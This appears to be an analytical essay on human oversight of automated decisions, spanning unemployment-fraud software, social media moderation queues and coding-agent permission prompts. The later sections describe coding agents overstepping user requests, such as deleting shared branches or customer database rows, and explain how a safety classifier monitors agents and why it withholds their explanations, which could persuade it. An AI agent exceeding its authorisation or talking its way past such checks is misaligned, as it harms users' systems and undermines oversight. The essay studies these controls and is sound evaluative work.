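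The EU AI Act might not have covered Michigan's MiDAS. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes a decision tree that turns "no reply" into "fraud". The Dutch model learned from past cases, so the Act would probably have covered it. The GDPR makes no such distinction and could have applied to MiDAS even if the Act did not.

California has written the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations cover important decisions about loans, housing, jobs, health care and similar matters. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has "the authority to make or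 change the decision". This definition covers two of the needs that the benefit cases exposed, information and authority, but sets no minimum time for a review. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a state unemployment agency.

A business whose reviewers meet that definition is also exempt from the duties that come with automated decisions, such as telling people in advance and, in many cases, letting them opt out. This gives businesses a strong incentive to overstate how independent their reviewers are.

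### Does requiring a person make a bad system look safe?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They accept the algorithm's mistakes and overrule its correct outputs, and requiring their involvement to be "meaningful" doesn't make them able to do better. The policies can then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

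Michigan's record gives him some support. The state's law on examining claims didn't stop the agency from building MiDAS, and the later review overturned 44% of the findings that had involved an investigator. After August 2015, only trained staff decided fraud cases. The agency made this change binding in a federal court settlement, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Yet in the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases. Not all of these cases were about fraud, some may have begun under the old system, and people are more likely to appeal a wrong decision. But the agency evidently still made many bad decisions after it put staff back in charge.

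Defenders of oversight can answer that the law was useful in Michigan even though the agency ignored it. It gave the Department of Labor grounds to object and the court a reason to reject a contractor's defence that it had acted in good faith. Without a rule requiring a person to examine claims, the state could have argued that MiDAS was working as intended. This is a good argument for having the rule, but it isn't evidence that people reviewing claims catch errors.

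In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux instead accepts that overseers will be unreliable and suggests treating them as democracies treat officials, whom they also don't fully trust. Overseers could serve limited terms, decide in groups and have to justify their decisions, which outsiders could challenge. This would address the Dutch problem of an official who follows the office's habits, but assigning several people to each case would cost several times as much as assigning one, so an agency could afford it only for the most serious decisions.

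Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. He doesn't propose removing people and letting the algorithm decide alone. His requirements could delay useful systems, because errors in a good system are rare and the evidence could take a long time to collect.

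The agency could have tested MiDAS in a few days in October 2013, before it took anyone's tax refund. Staff could have picked 20 of the system's first fraud findings at random and telephoned the people concerned. At the error rate the state later found, they would have expected about 17 of the 20 to be wrong. Even if only half of all the findings had been wrong, the chance of seeing fewer than five errors in the sample would have been under 1%.

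## Social media moderation: ranking the queue and working with fewer reviewers

Michigan could probably have afforded enough investigators to look at every fraud finding, but a large social media company can't hire enough people to look at every post. Facebook's users made about 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023, and the company had about 15,000 reviewers, according to figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Software therefore makes nearly all the decisions, and the company has to choose which few posts a person will see.

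### From a post to a decision

When someone publishes a post, software estimates how likely the post is to break the platform's rules. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the software may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and ranks less certain cases for people to review. Posts that look harmless stay up without review. For example, a company might remove posts with an estimated likelihood above 98%, leave up those below 20% and put the rest in the queue.

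Users can also report posts, but a report doesn't guarantee that a person will review the post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets its software settle a report if the software can assess the post without a reviewer. If the software removes a post, the author can appeal, and a reviewer may then see the post for the first time.

Most posts stay visible while they wait in the queue, so moderation is usually review after action. A harmful post causes harm during that wait, whereas a bank can hold an application for a day at little risk to itself.

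### Ranking the queue

Meta ranks the queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on users' reports, many of which concerned minor violations or none at all. Meta trains its software on every decision reviewers make, but their decisions on these posts did little to improve it.

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gives a formula for harm, the number of views multiplied by the harm of each view. A simple way to rank posts is to multiply the views each post is still expected to get by the harm of each view and the probability of a violation. The table compares three invented posts: a fake prize draw (mild harm), a video of graphic violence (serious) and a post that seems to encourage suicide (grave). The last two columns give their scores if each level of severity is 10 times as bad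 as the one below, and if it is 20 times as bad.

| Post | Chance of a violation | Expected further views | Score, 10 times | Score, 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake prize draw | 90% | 200,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Graphic violence | 20% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Encouraging suicide | 30% | 2,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |

Changing the weight from 10 to 20 reverses the whole order. Measurement can't determine which weight is right. Facebook wrote in 2018 that it couldn't compare such harms numerically, so it sorted them into categories and set priorities among those. But ranking categories in strict order also assigns weights, and extreme ones. Reviewers would reach the prize draw only after every grave post, however few people were likely to see those posts, and on a busy day they wouldn't reach it at all.

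The prize draw may not need a reviewer. At 90% the software is probably right, and wrongly removing a prize draw does little damage, so the company could remove it automatically and keep the reviewer for the other two. Facebook was moving this way in 2020, when a product manager said the company expected to automate more decisions on less severe posts that weren't spreading quickly, according to VentureBeat.

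### What a delay costs

A post gets most of its views soon after it appears. Suppose it gets half of its remaining views every six hours. A reviewer who removes it after a day prevents only a sixteenth of the views, even if the decision is correct.

Sending a post to review also delays the posts behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo's model puts a price on that delay, and Lykouris and Weng developed a similar idea for moderation, where the number of posts and the number of reviewers both change during the day. In their model, the software first decides whether to keep or remove the post for now. It then sends the post to a reviewer if

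*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the expected loss in each period if the software's decision stands, whether that means leaving up a harmful post or removing a good one. *ℓ* is the number of periods in which people would view the post, and *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting. The constant *β* sets how much queueing the company will accept. Even slightly doubtful posts get a reviewer when the queue is short, but as it grows, a post needs more at stake to get one.

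One of their simulations shows why a fixed threshold can fail. It has two types of post, one usually harmless and the other borderline, with a 54% chance of being harmful. The average loss from relying on the software is about four times as high for a borderline post as for a usually harmless one, which is a reason to send reviewers all the borderline posts. But about 2,000 of these arrive in each cycle of 5,000 periods, and the team can review only about 1,900, since it works at full strength for four fifths of the cycle and with very few people for the rest.

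The backlog therefore grows by about 100 posts per cycle and reaches about 10,000 after 100 cycles. If reviewers take the posts in order, by the fourth cycle every post waits more than 500 periods, and by then nobody would still be viewing it. The reviewers are as busy as before, but their work no longer prevents any harm.

Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the software stops sending borderline posts to reviewers once a handful are waiting, and decides them itself until the queue shrinks. In the simulation, this kept the average loss close to that of an ideal benchmark. Losses were much higher under the fixed rules, and under a rule that used the expected number of posts and reviewers but not the actual queue.

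A queue can also prevent the software from learning which posts are harmful. In a second simulation, 95% of the posts of one type were harmful, but the software started without this information. A simpler version of the rule always sent reviewers to the type with the most posts waiting, which was the other type. Nobody reviewed any posts of the harmful type, so the software kept leaving them up. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose label would be especially informative. This takes less reviewer time than a fixed labelling team, and it resembles the random checks that fraud investigators are reluctant to do.

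In the model, reviewers are always right and a post does the same harm in every period of its life. Real posts do most of their harm early, so the model probably underestimates the harm done in the first hours a post waits for review.

### Extra review for important accounts

From its creation, Meta's cross-check programme accepted delays in order to make fewer mistaken removals. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, examined the programme after a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed documents about it. The Board's 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes the programme as it worked then.

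Meta kept lists of accounts whose posts it would not remove without extra review. The lists included politicians, news organisations, celebrities, advertisers and other business partners, as well as users whose posts Meta had often removed by mistake. When choosing accounts, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to be to deal with a mistake. Journalists and campaigners had no clear way to get on the lists.

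If software or an ordinary reviewer found that a listed account's post broke the rules, the post stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team agreed, it sent the post to a second team that had more expertise and could make exceptions. Only the second team could order a removal. Difficult cases could go on to policy and legal staff, and then to the company's leaders. A post could get five reviews, counting the first, and the process ended if any reviewer found it acceptable.

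Under this arrangement, extra reviews can only reduce the number of posts removed. Suppose each extra reviewer recognises a bad post 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Meta then removes 81% of bad posts after two extra reviews (0.9 × 0.9) and 66% after four. If each reviewer also wrongly condemns 10% of good posts, Meta removes only 1% of good posts after two extra reviews. Meta told the Oversight Board that it preferred to leave up too much from these accounts, because of "the perception of censorship".

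Meta took more than five days on average to reach a decision. Posts from the United States took about 12 days, those from Afghanistan and Syria took about 17, and one post waited 222 days. Meta's target for the regional team's review was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on severity. Users could see and share the posts until Meta decided. In one case, a famous Brazilian footballer posted intimate images of another person without consent. The images stayed up for more than a day and got 56 million views, and Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

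In 2021 Meta added a second queue for posts from any user. Software selected posts that Meta had marked for removal but that might be acceptable, using factors such as their likely reach. The same regional teams reviewed these posts, but only after finishing those from the listed accounts. If the teams didn't get to a post within two to four days, Meta went ahead with the original decision.

When people reviewed these posts, they found that about 80% broke no rule (about 70% a few months later). Many of the posts that reviewers didn't reach in time were probably acceptable too, although the software had ranked them lower. A celebrity's bad post therefore stayed up while the queue was long, and an ordinary user's good post might never be reviewed.

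Meta used the share of overturned decisions to judge how well cross-check was working. For the listed accounts, that share ranged from 30% to 90% over a year. A high share could mean that the first reviewers made many mistakes or that later reviewers were lenient with powerful people. To tell which, someone would have to check a sample of the final decisions without knowing whose posts they were. Meta gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it had compared the accuracy of cross-check with that of its ordinary process.

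The Board recommended that Meta hide posts with severe violations until the review was finished, and hire enough reviewers for the posts it selected. It also wanted a separate queue for users whose speech matters for human rights, so that they wouldn't compete with business partners for reviewers. When a post is hidden during review, the delay harms the person who published it instead of the people the post might harm. That is reasonable for intimate images, but hiding a journalist's post by mistake could silence them during an election.

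### The reviewers go home

In spring 2020, the pandemic suddenly left platforms with far fewer reviewers. YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos without review, knowing that many of them would be acceptable. The other option it set out in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* was to remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, and leave up more harmful videos.

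From April to June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. For suspected extremism and danger to children, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. The overall rise looks unusually large when compared with the previous quarter, however. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives 9.0 million for the same months of 2019, so removals rose 27% in a year.

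Appeals also nearly doubled, from 166,000 to 325,000 (Tubefilter, 2020). YouTube had put more staff on appeals, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Reinstated videos therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 41,500 to about 162,500.

Removals and appeals grew at about the same rate, so just under 3% of removals led to an appeal in both quarters. The success rate of appeals was a better warning sign than the appeal rate, which showed nothing wrong.

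YouTube also reduced the harm of its mistakes. Normally, it can give a strike to the owner of a removed video, and repeated strikes can lead it to remove the owner's channel. During the shortage, YouTube generally didn't give strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident of a violation. Michigan's agency, by contrast, applied its heaviest penalty to findings that nobody had checked.

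A shortage of reviewers led YouTube to remove more content, but it led Facebook to remove less on some subjects. In its enforcement report for the same quarter, Facebook said that having fewer reviewers meant it had acted on less content about suicide and self-injury, and on less child sexual exploitation on Instagram. It relied heavily on people to find these violations and to train its software. It also couldn't always offer appeals.

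YouTube brought reviewers back later that year. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said the software lacked people's grasp of context and nuance, according to YouGov.

The episode shows that reviewers had been preventing many wrongful removals, but not how many. The 50% success rate on appeal may overstate the share of removals that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But many owners of acceptable videos never appealed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so some owners may not have noticed the removal. Owners also had less reason to appeal because they didn't receive a strike. If 10% of the removals were wrong, YouTube wrongly removed 1.1 million videos, about seven times as many as it reinstated.

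The true number of videos wrongly removed in spring 2020 could have been large. In a normal quarter, by YouTube's account, reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. That spring, many such videos got no review, and appeals could have restored only a small part of them.

The reviewer shortage was an imperfect comparison between people and software, because YouTube lowered its standard for removal at the same time and lockdowns probably changed what people uploaded and watched. The figures also leave out harmful videos that the software missed, which an experienced reviewer might have noticed.

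YouTube would have learned more from random samples. Its remaining reviewers could have judged 1,000 of the removed videos and 1,000 that the software had left up.

### Who does the reviewing

A reviewer needs to understand the language of a post and the rules that apply to it. Facebook's 15,000 reviewers spoke more than 50 languages between them in 2020. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes software that sends each post to someone with the right language and subject knowledge. This improves decisions but divides one large team into many small ones. Small teams need more spare time to keep their queues short, as the waiting times in the U.S. Bank example showed.

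Escalation can make the language problem worse. In cross-check, the second team knew the policies best but had no regional or language expertise, so it relied on translations and explanations from the team whose decision it was checking.

Reviewer training affects the statistics as well as the decisions. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the share of Instagram views that were of nudity or sexual activity appeared to rise by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples, which led them to label the same kind of material differently. A change of that size could easily hide a real improvement in the software.

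To check quality, a company can have two people review the same post without seeing each other's answers. If the only choices are to keep or remove a post, each reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of posts. Disagreements show where the rules are unclear and which cases to escalate. But comparing answers won't catch mistakes that both reviewers make because they learned the same wrong rule.

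Meta removed a report by a popular Urdu newspaper in India about a Taliban announcement on the education of women and girls, after two reviewers had both decided to take it down. Meta's rules allowed news reporting on dangerous groups, and the Oversight Board overturned the removal. The Board found that Meta couldn't explain the reviewers' decisions, and that moderators didn't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation. Meta also told reviewers to remove posts about dangerous groups when the author's intention was unclear, so the second reviewer may just have applied the same default as the first.

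A better test is to mix in posts whose correct answers experts have already agreed on, and count how many each reviewer gets right. The company should choose these posts from all parts of the queue, because a reviewer who is excellent on spam may be poor on satire. When a reviewer gets one wrong, even a one-line reason from them would help a trainer see whether they misread the post or misunderstood the rule.

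The work can also make people ill. Moderators may spend whole shifts looking at killings, child abuse and suicide. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had harmed their mental health. Ranking by severity makes this worse, since software handles the easy cases and leaves the most disturbing ones to people.

There is little evidence on what reduces the emotional effect of the work on reviewers. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested greyscale and blurred images with a working review team, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*. Greyscale eased the emotional effect, but reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to handle. The settlement with Facebook called for tools that show videos in black and white and mute the sound by default. Greyscale is simple to add and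 easy to turn off when colour matters. But the experiment measured how reviewers felt around the time of the work, so it can't show whether fewer reviewers become ill after a year or two.

### Replacing contract reviewers with AI

Companies are now reducing their review teams by choice. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these firms and says Meta's new AI tools use large language models. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June.

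The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI would take over more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year. The headline's 90% therefore doesn't apply to all content moderation, and it doesn't measure how many people will lose their jobs.

Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok is also cutting moderators and that dismissed workers are contesting the decision. In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, Israel (2026) describes layoffs of hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. The companies are also moving some of the work elsewhere, so AI has not taken over all of the lost jobs.

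Meta (2026) reports that, in early tests, its new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In one example, someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with any of these steps, but the AI had information the reviewer lacked and identified the combination as a theft.

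The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta previously covered about 80 languages. They can handle a sudden rise in posts without a backlog and could spare people much of the repetitive work with graphic images. Meta says it will deploy each system only after that system has consistently outperformed the current method. People will still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against a disabled account and reports to the police.

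These are good reasons to automate some of the work, particularly scam detection, where patterns across accounts matter more than the meaning of a sentence. They give less support for automating decisions about satire, news reporting or local slang. Meta doesn't give the number of cases in its tests or say who decided which answers were mistakes. A system that beats reviewers overall could do worse than them in a language with few speakers, and the average would hardly change.

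Critics worry most about such places. APC, an association that campaigns on internet rights, argues in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that weak moderation there has let online abuse turn into persecution offline. It cites X, where the use of two kinds of slur rose by 58% and 62% after Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed much of its safety staff. But Musk also changed the rules and let banned users return, so the rise doesn't show how much difference the staff cuts made. APC also criticises the old system for relying on underpaid contractors and often being slow to answer appeals.

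So far, the critics' case rests mainly on possible harm. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies Meta's plan as a hazard because the reports it draws on describe no actual harm. The lack of reported harm is only weak reassurance, since wrongly removed posts and missed threats rarely make the news.

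The EU's Digital Services Act should make the effects easier to see. Platforms must report how many complaints they receive about their decisions, how many decisions they reverse, and the possible error rate of their automated systems. The largest platforms must also report accuracy indicators for each official EU language. The Act also bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

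Error rates in transparency reports are easy to misread because they depend on what the company divides by. YouTube's reinstatements in spring 2020 were 50% of appeals but 1.4% of removals. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced worldwide on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. People produced hundreds of billions of items, and Meta had no reason to remove nearly all of them. If they posted 200 billion items and Meta removed 1 billion, wrongly removing 0.1% of everything posted would mean 200 million wrongful removals, or one removal in five. Meta said the rate stayed about the same in the following quarter, except for a short period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

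Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much harmful content people see, which it has so far estimated by having reviewers label random samples. If similar models do the moderating and the measuring, they may miss the same posts, and the estimate will then be too low. Having reviewers label the samples takes little work for a company of Meta's size. If one view in a thousand is of harmful content, a random sample of 100,000 views will contain about 100 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. At a minute per view, labelling the sample would take about 1,700 hours, or a month's full-time work for about ten people.

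## Coding agents: users who approve each action

The user of a coding agent has to review its actions in the middle of other work, unlike Meta's reviewers, who judge posts as their job. When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, for example, the agent reads the project's files, changes some of them and runs commands. Those commands can install software, delete data or send it over the internet. Before many of these steps, the agent shows a permission prompt and continues only if the developer approves. This is review before action, and it can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

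Checking only the finished code would miss some of the harm an agent can do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its Manual mode, the default until August 2026, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

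The developer often has little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most approval prompts in real products show only the command, on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

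### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading.

Users may well approve commands without checking them, but the approval rate can't show this, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 commands, 5 of them dangerous, and refuses 25 harmless ones because they would rather do the step another way. The approval rate is 97.0% if the user also catches all five dangerous commands and 97.5% if they catch none. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become careless, the agent may have started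 proposing more sensible commands, or the people who refused most often may have changed their settings.

Users object much more often to plans. Claude Code can write a plan of its intended changes and wait for the user to accept it before changing any code, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan is easier to judge than a command, because it comes before the work starts and the user can compare it with what they wanted. But a rejection usually doesn't mean that the user has caught something dangerous, since it is also the normal way to ask for a different approach. Reviewing bigger decisions doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the agent was assigned an option to favour, and 50 professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

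Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules allowed any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Users also admit that they don't always read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 107 software practitioners, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. However, more than three quarters said they looked harder when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges on the computer.

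Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

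### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, researchers have to show them commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

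The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic check, a second AI model that examines commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they stopped.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
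| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person to the check would therefore have stopped six more commands, or one for every 175 sessions. Every session in the study contained a dangerous command. Such commands are much rarer in real work, so a user would have to answer prompts for far longer to stop one that the check had missed.

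The testers also tended to miss what the check missed. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the commands it allowed instead of 6.

Here *e*, the term used earlier in valuing a review, is 0.136. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and the damage would cost $10,000. The expected loss is then $1 per prompt, and a reviewer like these testers prevents about 14 cents of it. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and the developer's time costs $100 an hour, the review costs 28 cents, twice what it saves. If the damage would cost $1 million, the same inattentive reviewer prevents $13.60 of expected loss per prompt, and asking for approval is worthwhile.

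Testers got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts faster from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so showing them fewer prompts would not by itself make them good reviewers.

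The company that paid for the study sells the check and was about to make it the default. A modest bias in the design wouldn't reverse so large a result, but 13.6% may be a poor estimate of how real users behave. The testers had no project at risk and may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. Developers at work know what they asked for and which files matter. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a harmful command in real work often looks like a reasonable next step.

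Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results fit two explanations. Either everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none. If the second is true, some users are excellent reviewers, and a company should find out who they are before it takes the decision away from them. Planting several dangerous commands per tester could have shown which explanation is right.

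The study also leaves out safe commands. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the 89% catch rate means little without knowing how many good actions the check blocks. Anthropic had reported in March that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. That version also missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had really gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

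People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and participants who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of these. The actions were described in plain language, and participants had practised on examples beforehand. Bad actions also made up 39% of the total, so a participant who had just refused one had reason to expect another.

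Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a database that customers depend on. In auto mode, where the check replaces the user's approval, the figure was 2.4%.

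Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. The company had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes systems, so users who followed that advice would have had their worst accidents in manual sessions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, making auto mode the one with the higher rate. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study but adds little to it.

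### Searching for something that is almost never there

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a simplified version of checking luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

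Wolfe and colleagues looked for remedies in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). The volunteers had become more willing to decide that no tool was present, but no worse at telling a tool from other objects. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short periods of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again.

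Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport can measure how many each screener catches.

An employer could do the same with coding agents, since the vendor's study has already shown how to change the text of an approval prompt without running anything dangerous. If a company planted 200 dangerous commands among its developers' prompts over a few months and the developers stopped 27, their catch rate would probably be between 9% and 18%. The company could also tell each developer immediately what they had missed. The planted commands would have to resemble agents' real mistakes, or developers would just learn to recognise the tests. A short training session made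 up mostly of dangerous commands would cost even less.

These methods may transfer badly, however. A screener is paid to look at every bag and has to find a weapon hidden among other objects, whereas a dangerous command is in plain sight and a developer approves it because they didn't read or understand it. Feedback might get developers to read commands, but a developer who can't tell what a script will do needs a better approval prompt, perhaps one that lists the files the script would delete. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely, but they may just be more careful people.

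A third remedy is to remove most of the safe cases before a person sees the queue. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check performs as it did in March. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 safe ones. About one in six of the actions a person reviewed would then be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

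Auto mode uses such a filter, but it usually sends the blocked action back to the agent instead of to a person. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. In newer versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan.

The user's own rules apply first, and can allow particular commands, forbid them or require a prompt. The agent can then read files and edit most files inside the project unchecked, since the user can see and undo the edits later. The classifier, a second AI model, checks nearly everything else. In the March version, it first gave a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and if the answer was no, it checked the action again with more reasoning. Like raising the threshold for blocking, this second check cut the share of ordinary actions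 wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it with a plausible argument, such as that the user had already agreed. Human reviewers could also benefit from not seeing the explanations, since the fraud agent gave convincing reasons for its wrong verdicts.

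The hardest part is deciding what the user has agreed to. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old working copies of the code). The agent began deleting copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The user can best resolve such doubt because they know what they meant.

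By default, the classifier blocks some actions whatever the user says, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination that the user's organisation doesn't trust. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier can approve other dangerous actions if the user asks for them specifically. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

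After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets a prompt. Approving the action turns auto mode back on. In runs where no user is available, the agent carries on without the blocked action.

This is a form of escalation, and it depends on users being more careful with these prompts than the testers were with theirs. The testers approved 85% of the commands that the check had blocked. Users may take a rare prompt more seriously, especially if they know that the classifier has blocked several actions. But Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If so, most of these prompts will be false alarms too, and users may learn to approve them. Anthropic could find out by measuring how often users approve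 after a pause and what the approved actions did.

### Actions that still go to the user

Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), one of Anthropic's accounts of its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this. He turns off auto mode when the agent works on live systems and checks each action by hand because of "how catastrophic" a mistake could be.

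The size of the possible loss is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't make that person a better reviewer. When the engineer leaves auto mode, he also loses the classifier. By the controlled study's figures, he would be replacing a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands with one that stops 14%. He is probably far more attentive than the average tester, and he knows his own systems, but he would have to catch about nine in ten dangerous commands to match the classifier. It would be safer for the engineer and the classifier to examine the same action, so that either could stop it.

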